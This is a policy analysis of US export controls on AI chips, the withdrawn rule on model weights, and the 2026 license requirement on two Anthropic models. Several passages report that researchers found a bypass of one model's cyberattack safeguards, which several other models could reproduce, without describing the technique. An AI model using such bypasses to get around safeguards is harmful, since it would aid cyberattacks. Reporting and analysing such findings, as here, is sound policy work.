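In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security put this into a rule. Officials would review applications to sell certain chips to buyers in China case by case, instead of presuming denial. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and it must already have been on sale in the United States. The H200 qualifies easily. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, within half a percent of the limit, so officials evidently chose the limits to fit these two products.

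An exporter must also certify that:

- American customers will not wait longer for their own chips as a result;
- shipments of the product to China will not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States;
- the buyer will screen remote users and keep out prohibited ones;
- an independent American laboratory will test samples of each shipment in the United States.

The last condition makes the measurement part of the control, much as an independent test would for a machine tool. But the rule did not change 3A090. An H200 still needs a license because its TPP is more than three times the limit of 4,800. The limit determines which sales need review, and officials can quickly change their policy on approving them.

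Very few H200s reached China in the following months. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on July 14 that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) shows that American licensing was not the main reason. Beijing was also deciding which companies could buy.

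In July, China was considering whether to allow imports of about 200,000 H200s, less than half of what its companies had requested (Zafar 2026, *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*). The first deliveries came in August, with 10,000 chips each going to ByteDance and Tencent, according to the *Financial Times* (cited in Moon 2026, *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*). Their American licenses allowed up to about 100,000 chips apiece, but most of those had to stay outside mainland China (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

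### Can China get comparable chips elsewhere?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that restrictions help Huawei build a protected home market. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, replies that the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment for making them. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports both positions. Both men have a commercial interest, since Nvidia wants to sell chips in China and Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers.

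This is a dispute about foreign availability, but Part 768, the government's procedure for settling such disputes, does not cover it. That is because BIS controls the chips for "regional stability", which counts as a foreign policy reason. In 2023 BIS invited the public to send information on what Chinese companies could make, but it did not commit to doing anything in response.

The four criteria of Part 768 are still useful for sorting the evidence. Huawei is clearly a non-US source, even if some of its earlier chips contained parts from TSMC, and its chips are on sale in China. On quality, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's Ascend 910C does about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of about 12,500. That is about four fifths of the H200's TPP and more than five times the H20's. Huang's argument was therefore strong for the H20, at least for training,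 because the government was withholding a chip that calculated more slowly than one Huawei already sold. The argument is weaker for the H200, and weaker still for Nvidia's newest chips.

Quantity is the hardest criterion to judge. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its AI chips that year. James reports that by August 2026 Chinese chips had taken over the home market, which suggests that output has grown considerably since. But Chinese companies had just asked to buy more than 400,000 H200s, and they would be unlikely to do so against their government's wishes if domestic chips met their needs. *Game-changer?* (Feng 2026) reports analysts' view that Beijing allowed the purchases to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still pursuing self-sufficiency.

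A few hundred thousand Huawei chips might well meet China's military needs, which is the only test of sufficient supply in Part 768. But the chip controls have the wider aim of keeping Chinese AI developers as a whole behind American ones, and for that purpose the supply is insufficient as long as those developers are short of chips.

It is less clear whether the controls created the substitutes. Chinese experts quoted in *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, expect American pressure to speed up the shift to domestic chips, and it probably does. But China had made self-sufficiency in chips a goal years before 2022, and its own import limits kept Nvidia out in 2025 and 2026, when Washington was willing to allow sales. The rise of Chinese chips is therefore partly a result of Beijing's own policies, and licensing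 more H200s would not necessarily reverse it.

### Smuggled chips

Any shortage of AI chips in China is smaller than one would infer from official sales figures. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026), a SemiAnalysis report from December 4, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If each chip draws 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly 750,000 to 1.1 million chips. The estimate depends on SemiAnalysis's own data, and the conversion to a chip count is rough, but even a fifth of that number would be several times the 20,000 H200s that ByteDance and Tencent received in August in the first legal deliveries.

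Investigators have focused on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) summarizes reports that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia totaled $12 billion and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Huang resigned in November 2026 after reports about a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and Nvidia reinstated him later that month.

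In May 2025, Huang said there was no evidence that AI chips had been diverted. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that after eleven hours of questioning in the House, Huang admitted that some had ended up in China. His defense is that Nvidia did not know. CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026) contrasts his testimony with his earlier remarks.

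### Renting computing power

Chinese developers could also use Nvidia chips lawfully without importing them. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent thousands of H100s in Singapore or Malaysia, with only data crossing the border, and train a model on chips that would have needed a license to be exported to China.

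On November 19, 2026, a new rule closed much of this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows they are for a data center that will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Officials decide applications case by case.

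The text refers throughout to "advanced SI semiconductors". Since Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, official documents have used "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The new name does not affect which chips the rule covers, because coverage still depends on their TPP.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. A customer reaches that level with 758 H100s or H200s (758 × 15,832 is just over 12 million), or with somewhat more than 300 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The law firm adds several details:

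- **Linked data centers** count as one if their operators connect them to share work as a single system.
- **Later changes of use** need a license too. An operator who bought chips for local customers cannot start renting more than the limit to a Chinese company without one.
- **Foreign-made equipment** gets no allowance for small amounts of US content. A controlled chip stays under the rule inside any server.

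Data centers that were already selling this much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions".

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s with a combined TPP of 32.4 million, 2.7 times the new threshold. The run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or two months. A company renting 757 H800s, one fewer than the limit, could in principle do the same work in about five months. Leading developers now do far larger runs, so the rule would slow a company trying to match them much more than one satisfied with a 2024-level model.

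### The exemption and the five countries

The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which videos or products a user sees. BIS reasons that they do not pose the same threat. The exemption matters to Chinese internet companies, which serve large numbers of foreign users from data centers abroad. But the exemption depends on how the customer uses the chips, and the same chips can later train a language model. An operator therefore has to know what its customer is running, and cloud companies normally try not to look at that.

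The rule also requires licenses for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies based in the United States are exempt if the exporters report to BIS. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. If countries tolerate evasion, BIS threatens import restrictions, a lower status in the export control system, or Entity List penalties for the companies involved. BIS also tightened the 2025 rule for chip factories and formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which had never been in force in practice.

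### Criticism of the enforcement

Senators from both parties criticized Nvidia and the government at a hearing on December 3. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked why the government had let Nvidia put profits ahead of national security (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A Republican senator had already demanded the letters that the Commerce Department sent to Nvidia, which would show what officials had told the company about Megaspeed. Chris McGuire thinks the hearing did not settle the main question of how many chips went to China and by what route (McGuire 2026, *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Council on Foreign Relations).

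The new rule also has critics. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that this had never happened before. The arrangement fits the pattern of 2022, when BIS acted quickly on chips once the White House had decided what it wanted, but it also suggests that the White House did not trust BIS to write the rule.

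Morrison Foerster objects to the rule's treatment of existing data centers, whose operators bought the chips when BIS's published advice was that renting out computing power needed no license. The firm also calls some of the government's claims about the legal status of these rentals "contestable". The government replies that the rule only extends existing restrictions, since a Chinese company already needed a license to buy these chips and should not be able to get the same computing power by renting them.

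The harder problem for BIS is identifying who is renting. The license requirement depends on what the supplier knows about a data center's customers. A Chinese company can rent through a subsidiary or an intermediary that conceals its owner, or spread its work over several unconnected data centers and stay below the limit in each. The rule requires chip exporters and data centers to investigate direct and indirect ownership, and gives them a strong reason to do it well, since a careless operator could lose its supply of chips. But Nvidia was also supposed to know its customers, and when asked about Megaspeed, it said it did not know where the chips went.

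### How chips do on the four questions

An exporter can easily tell whether it has a controlled chip, because it can calculate TPP from a data sheet with a few multiplications and an independent laboratory can check the result. Chips are as easy to classify in this way as milling machines. Compliance gets harder as the controls move beyond the chip itself, because no data sheet shows a customer's ultimate parent company or whether two data centers count as linked.

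The thresholds do little to separate dangerous uses from ordinary ones, since an H100 can help design a missile or translate text. In 2023 BIS acknowledged that China's policy of combining military and civilian work made it hard to identify purely civilian buyers, and chose to restrict the fastest chips for everyone. The entry stays workable because few products exceed the limit. BIS has tried to separate uses only in marginal cases, through the exemption for recommender systems.

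The United States and its partners still hold most of the supply, which is the main reason the controls have had any effect. A chip factory is much harder to copy than a program. But Huawei's progress means BIS can no longer say, as it did in 2023, that China does not make these items. The U.S. and allied advantage is now mostly in quality and volume.

Chips do worst on whether authorities can detect and stop transfers. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so it is much easier to smuggle than a milling machine and far more profitable. If the SemiAnalysis estimate is even roughly right, customs officers missed hundreds of thousands of chips.

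BIS has had to change what it measures each time a company found a product or arrangement that satisfied the rule and still delivered the computing power. After BIS limited the speed of connections between chips, Nvidia sold chips with slower connections. After BIS limited processing speed and performance density, Nvidia sold a slower chip with fast memory. By the time officials looked at memory, Chinese companies were renting the fastest chips abroad. In four years, the unit of control went from a single chip's speed to the total computing power that one customer uses. Port inspections cannot reveal that total, and BIS will know it mainly from the reports and license applications of the companies that sell the computing power.

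## 2025: The first rule on model weights and its withdrawal

A Chinese company can rent chips abroad to train its own model, but it does not need to train one if it can get someone else's finished model. The most valuable part of a finished model is its weights, which are just a file. Llama 3.1 405B, which the American company Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

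The Biden administration tried to put model weights on the Commerce Control List through its AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Most of the rule set conditions and country quotas for chips, but a shorter part created entry 4E091 for model weights. The E in the entry number means the bureau classed weights with know-how rather than software.

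### What 4E091 covered

BIS chose to control the weights because the other parts of a model are harder to keep secret. Developers often publish a model's architecture (the arrangement of its calculations), and rivals can reconstruct much of the supporting code. Without the weights, the program produces meaningless output, and making new ones takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. Having the weights also makes it easier to remove the safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping to build a weapon. A single theft could give someone the model's full abilities permanently, and BIS gave the example of a terrorist group obtaining the weights.

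The entry covered a model's weights, meaning any values it learned in training, if the developer had used 10^26 or more operations to train it and had not published the weights. The total included later training, such as fine-tuning, but not collecting or preparing the data.

An H100 running at its full 16-bit speed would need 28 million hours to do 10^26 operations. If chips average 40 percent of full speed during training, 20,000 H100s would need about five months. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had also used 10^26 operations as a threshold for which developers had to report to the government.

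BIS gave two reasons for setting the limit there. Models below it were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources, so controlling them would be ineffective. Government experts also expected the next generation of models, which would be above the limit, to make dangerous activities significantly easier. Goodman and colleagues had proposed a similar floor and ceiling for supercomputers in 1995. But they had asked engineers what machine each military task needed, while BIS had only a forecast about models that mostly did not exist yet.

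### Who could receive the weights

The rule required a license for every country but exempted recipients BIS trusted, which were companies headquartered in the United States or in 18 partners: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the European Union. These companies could keep controlled weights in data centers almost anywhere if the sites met security standards, but not in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS would normally refuse a license to a company based anywhere else. An American cloud company could therefore hold the weights at a data center in India, where an Indian company normally could not.

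Permanent employees of companies based in these countries needed no license to work with the weights in the United States, whatever their nationality. Chipmakers had asked BIS for a similar exemption in 2019.

BIS also deliberately allowed people abroad to use the models over the internet. In June 2026, the Commerce Department tried to block that access for two Anthropic models.

Customs officers cannot see a file leave the country, so the rule relied on security at the places where companies stored the weights. Under the rule, archived as AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), companies had to keep the weights on devices that held no other organization's data and limit how fast information could leave through every connection. If someone could extract the weights through a connection in six months or less, the company could offer only a narrow interface there, such as one that answers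 users' questions. Extracting 810 gigabytes in six months requires about 51 kilobytes per second, far slower than an ordinary home connection. Outside assessors were to certify each year that the data centers met the basic security standard.

### Weights trained abroad

A control on American weights would not stop a company from training an equivalent model in another country. BIS therefore extended 4E091 to weights made abroad on chips subject to US rules, treating the weights as a product of the data center where they were trained. Most of the advanced chips that foreign developers could buy were subject to those rules.

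A company in the United Arab Emirates that used Nvidia chips to train a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations would have needed a license to copy the weights to its own data center in Egypt, and BIS would normally have refused. Fine-tuning the model on Chinese chips would not have changed that. But the company could have posted the weights online for anyone to download, including the Chinese army, because the entry did not cover published weights. The rule gave foreign developers that could not get a license a reason to publish.

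BIS would also have found it hard to enforce this part. A weights file does not show which chips produced it, and a developer in a country with no similar law has little reason to disclose them. BIS had more influence over cloud companies. It warned them that they might be aiding a violation if they trained a controlled model for a customer with a foreign parent outside the trusted group and the customer then sent the weights abroad without a license.

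### A foreign availability test inside the entry

BIS exempted published weights partly because it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open models outweighed the risks. Small research groups could use them to study safety, and small companies had built some of the best translation tools on them.

The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the strongest open one. BIS reasoned that nobody would steal a model when they could download a better one. This in effect built a foreign availability test into the control, and the test worked automatically. Exporters did not have to file a claim and wait for a finding, as they do under Part 768, which would not have applied to weights anyway, just as it does not apply to chips. In 1996, by contrast, the government had suspended the availability test for encryption,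 another product that anyone could copy.

The test counted only published weights. An equally capable closed foreign model, even one whose owner sold copies, would not have exempted an American model from control.

Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open model by training compute in January 2025, illustrates where the limit stood at the time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve the weights. Meta trained the model on about 15.6 trillion tokens.

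6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Meta reported the same figure, which is 38 percent of the threshold, so the open models did not yet affect the limit. If someone had later published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the rule would no longer have controlled closed models trained with fewer.

The rule also let people add computation to an open model without making the result subject to control, up to 2 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the amount needed to match the strongest open model, whichever was higher. This made no difference for Llama, since 3.8 × 10^25 plus 2 × 10^25 is well below the 10^26 threshold. The allowance would have started to matter once an open model reached about 8 × 10^25.

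The wording was flawed, though, because BIS compared how powerful the models were in its explanation but compared numbers of operations in the entry itself. A closed model was not controlled if its developer had used fewer operations than "the number needed" to train a model as capable as the best published one. DeepSeek's V3, an open model, shows why the difference matters. It uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The same rule of thumb gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of Llama's total, yet V3 did better than Llama on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek reported.

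On January 20, 2025, a week after the rule took effect, DeepSeek published R1, a version of V3 trained to reason at length before answering. In DeepSeek's tests, it came close to o1, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model. According to the paper the company published in *Nature* that September, the extra training took about 147,000 chip-hours, roughly 5 percent of what V3 took.

Whether R1 raised the limit depended on how officials estimated the number of operations needed to train a model that good. If they had used DeepSeek's own training run, the estimate would have been a few times 10^24 and the limit would have stayed at 10^26. A closed American model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would then have remained under control even if it was weaker than R1, which anyone could download. If they had instead estimated what a typical American laboratory would have needed, the limit might have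 risen. The entry left this to the exporter's judgment or to guidance from BIS, the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department. The test would have worked well if open models had caught up by using more computing power, but DeepSeek used less.

### Training compute as a measure of capability

BIS called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. For a given architecture, more compute generally produces a better model. Developers also decide how much compute to use before they start training, so they know in advance whether the model will be controlled. A benchmark score is available only after training, and a developer can raise or lower it by choosing what to train on. BIS said it would consider better measures as they appeared.

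Training compute, like a chip's TPP, is easy to count. But TPP measures what a chip can do, whereas training compute measures only what went into a model, and the same amount of compute yields a more capable model every year. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. At that pace, a model trained with 10^26 operations in January 2025 could have been matched by November 2026 with about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, and the threshold would not have covered the newer model.

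Training with more compute also does not guarantee a better model, because developers can change how they use it. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI had gained more from the later stages of training than from enlarging the first.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, weakens the measure further. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 questions with worked answers from a Google model. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, at most 2.5 × 10^19 operations at the chips' 16-bit speed, or about a four-millionth of the threshold. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics by up to 27 percent. The open model was already good, and mathematics contests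 are a narrow test, so this result does not show that 26 minutes of training can produce a frontier model. Still, the open model gained skills that Google had paid to develop, and the count under 4E091 would apparently have left out the Google model's computation, because preparing training data did not count.

Some capability also comes from the computation a model uses when answering. OpenAI reported in 2024 that o1 solved 74 percent of the problems in a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad with one attempt at each. With the same weights, and therefore the same training compute, it solved 83 percent by taking the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93 percent by using a scoring method to choose among 1,000 attempts.

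The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a shift toward inference computation could undermine rules based on training compute. It could also make stolen weights less valuable, because a thief would need many chips to get the best results from them. On that view, the training-compute threshold becomes less useful and the control on chips more useful.

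A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 45 and 148 models will exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, while a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date would cover a steadier 14 to 16 new models a year. BIS's exemption for models less powerful than the best open-weight model was meant to remove some of the excess, but it could only remove models from control. Controlling a dangerous model below the threshold, such as one trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, would have required a new rule.

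In a 2024 study, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds mainly as a first filter for picking out models to examine more closely. That seems to be the best use of them. Under 4E091, however, the threshold alone determined whether a model needed a license, and officials examined the model more closely only if the exporter asked for an exemption.

### Objections to the rule and the case for it

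Nearly all the prominent objections concerned chips. Nvidia, like the chipmakers' association, complained that the rule covered mainstream products, including technology in ordinary gaming computers. Ken Glueck, an executive at the cloud company Oracle, warned that it would shrink the market open to American companies by 80 percent and hand it to Chinese ones. The figure is hard to reconcile with a rule that left the United States and 18 partners almost unrestricted. Microsoft broadly accepted security conditions on data centers but asked the new administration to drop the quotas, arguing that countries such as Switzerland, Poland and India would turn to China if they could not count on American supply.

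The European Commission objected that the rule divided the EU. Only ten of the 27 members were on the trusted list, although goods move freely among all of them. Two commissioners said that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The objection was strong because the controls depend on cooperation from allies, and BIS had publicly ranked them.

The weights entry drew less attention, probably because it placed little burden on American companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) noted that developers already closely guarded their most advanced weights, and foreign customers could still use the models online. BIS presented the whole rule as a way to let trusted partners benefit from AI while keeping it from people who would use it for weapons, cyberattacks or mass surveillance. Releasing the strongest weights in stages would also give the government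 time to learn what each generation could do before copies spread. Anthropic, which competes with the developers that the rule would have held back, supported the rule and in April 2025 asked the government to keep and strengthen it.

The argument for buying time is sound for weights, since a government cannot recall a copied file. But a license requirement does not stop theft. The entry would have stopped a company from handing its weights to an unsafe customer, which few American developers wanted to do anyway. The security standard was the useful part against theft, but it applied to weights sent abroad under the exemption, so a laboratory that kept its weights in the United States and exported nothing did not have to meet it.

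### Withdrawn before anyone had to comply

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, a week before President Trump took office, but companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it. On May 13 BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. It told officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS said the rule "stifled American innovation", as quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Also on May 13, Nvidia announced that it would sell 18,000 of its newest chips to a company in Saudi Arabia, a country the rule would have placed under a quota.

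The formal repeal took another 18 months. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) included it in the rule on renting chips abroad. Until then, 4E091 remained in the regulations, but BIS never enforced it.

The November rule contained no new control on weights, so the government has had no working list entry for them since May 2025. An American company that wants to send its best model's weights to a buyer abroad has to check who the buyer is and what the buyer intends to do with them, but it has no technical threshold to compare the weights with. When the Commerce Department decided in June 2026 that two of Anthropic's models were too dangerous for foreigners to use, it had to name them in a letter.

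## June 2026: The license requirement for two Anthropic models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they shared one underlying model but had different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had filters meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and Anthropic gave access only to a small group of vetted organizations for defensive security work. Both were hosted models, so users sent requests over the internet while the weights stayed on the servers. Three days after the release, the Commerce Department required a license for any export of either model.

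### Eighteen days

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and sells it computing power, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

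Until further notice, Anthropic needed a license to export, re-export or transfer the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in News Times (2026). A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, or any organization not incorporated in the United States, so the requirement applied to Anthropic's foreign engineers. The Miami Herald reported that the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", and Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply.

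Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Many requests also reach a model through other companies' software, such as a coding tool or a sales platform, so the developer may not know who the user is. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's alert, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to trace every internal tool and automated agent that could call the models, because foreign employees might be using them indirectly.

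Within hours Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including the Americans whom the letter did not cover, but kept its other models running. Export controls rarely stop an item so completely. Anthropic could cut off all access because every request went through systems it controlled, but it could not separate the users the government worried about from the rest. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the ban was hampering legitimate defensive work (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

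On June 26 Lutnick eased the requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, which cited "significant progress" in the talks and attached a list of organizations that could receive the model without a license. The exemption covered foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed blocked, so the government allowed the return of the model with fewer safeguards first, probably because it could name the users of Mythos 5, while Fable 5 was for the general public.

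Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models on June 30, and access returned the next day. Baran lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- detect security risks and report them to the government;
- work with officials on how it releases current and future models;
- disclose malicious activity involving either model.

Commerce reserved the right to bring the requirement back if Anthropic failed to meet these obligations or if circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its strongest new models, staff to help with the testing, and computing power for government research. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said the two sides had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

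Export licenses normally concern an item and a buyer, but these terms concern how a company will behave, including with models it has not built yet. On June 2, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of new models and, as Rasser notes, expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department was deciding who could use two Anthropic models.

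### The government's reasons and Anthropic's answer

The letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave the fullest account of the government's reasons, which the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated the bypass, and that Anthropic had refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He described the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the weaknesses the bypass revealed were minor and already known.

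Other reported reasons have less support. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions a concern that a group linked to China might use the bypass to access Mythos's abilities, but cautions that this rests on anonymous sources. Some observers suspected retaliation. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on how its models could be used, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June letter. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities.

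None of this proves retaliation, and the government did have a report from a company invested in Anthropic. But officials had no published standard to point to, so outsiders could not tell whether they would have treated another developer the same way.

Anthropic's main defense was that other models could do the same. It tested eight, and all could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. Five were its own older or smaller models, two came from OpenAI, and one was Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. This is a foreign availability argument, although only Kimi would count under Commerce's criteria for ordinary goods. Kimi comes from a non-US source, a buyer in China can get it, and quantity hardly matters for software.

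The argument is weaker on comparable quality. Kimi matched Fable 5 only on the results in one report. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If a wider bypass had exposed those abilities through Fable 5, no foreign product would have been comparable. By June 30 nobody had found such a bypass, though Anthropic expected that someone eventually would. The foreign availability test compares what two products do now and does not account for the chance that a product's safeguards will fail later.

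So Anthropic had a strong case against treating that one report as an emergency and a weaker case against controlling the model at all. Even if the government's procedure covered a control imposed by letter, the Secretary would have had four months to decide a claim.

Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming. If eight other models could already do what it blocks, these extra refusals inconvenience users for only a small gain in security.

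### Two legal grounds

Bloomberg published the Commerce letter on June 16. It was an "is informed" letter that cited two provisions.

The first is a rule on military intelligence in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for finding that risk, but it finds no precedent for using the rule to require a license for every foreigner in the world.

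The Harvard Law Review essay on the case called the choice odd because the letter did not specify which military intelligence uses the models made possible. The government could answer that a Chinese agency can open an account through a front company in any country. BIS extended the chip controls to dozens of other countries in 2023 for the same reason. That reasoning might justify checks on suspicious accounts abroad, but it does much less to explain a license requirement for a Canadian programmer at an American company.

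The second provision is the power to impose interim controls under Section 1758 of the 2018 Act. An export control expert told the Miami Herald that the department had never used this power before. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Egan, 2026), by a former legal adviser at the National Security Council and the State Department, also treats the controls as unprecedented.

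A model may not be a "technology" in the Act's sense. Mayer Brown points out that the letter never identified an item that the models were necessary to develop, produce or use. BIS could rely on its 2020 position that Section 1758 also covers goods and software. But if the model is software, the government would have trouble restricting foreign users inside the United States, because the deemed-export rule covers technology but not compiled programs (object code).

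### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Rozenshtein separates three things that the government might be controlling: the weights, the answers, and access to the running model.

The weights fit export law best, and the 2025 rule had already put them on the control list. But ordinary users never receive weights, so a control on them would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including, as Rozenshtein warned, some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, go further and say that a ban on foreign nationals locks most engineers at American labs out of their own best models. They say that up to 70 percent of technical staff are foreign-born. Many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, so the share locked out must be lower.

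Access is harder to fit into the rules. If a programmer in Toronto sends a question to Fable 5, Anthropic's servers send back an answer, but the model does not move. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

The letter's main sentence covers exporting the models and doesn't mention using them. A lawyer who thought that access was not an export could have read it as a control on the weights alone. Commerce evidently meant to control access too, because it wrote in its June 26 letter of letting trusted partners "access" Mythos 5. Anthropic faced threatened penalties and had about an hour to decide, so it had little reason to test the narrower reading.

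For a foreign person inside the United States, the government would have to show a "release", the legal term for letting someone learn controlled technology. The Harvard essay argues that the government probably couldn't. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release and that potential access is not one, because neither reveals the technology. Someone who chats with Fable 5 sees no weights, source code or architecture.

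BIS's own advice that cloud services are not exports is also an obstacle to requiring licenses for users abroad. BIS gave that advice in three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June 2026. Mayer Brown notes that they also apply to software used on a remote server. In January, the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use of controlled items, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover such use. This is weaker evidence than the opinions, because legislators sometimes pass bills to settle a doubt.

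The best argument for treating access to a model as a release is that a rival can acquire a good part of the model's ability through distillation, which means training its own model on enough of the answers. Anthropic cannot easily dismiss this argument, because it has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign labs extract abilities from its models this way.

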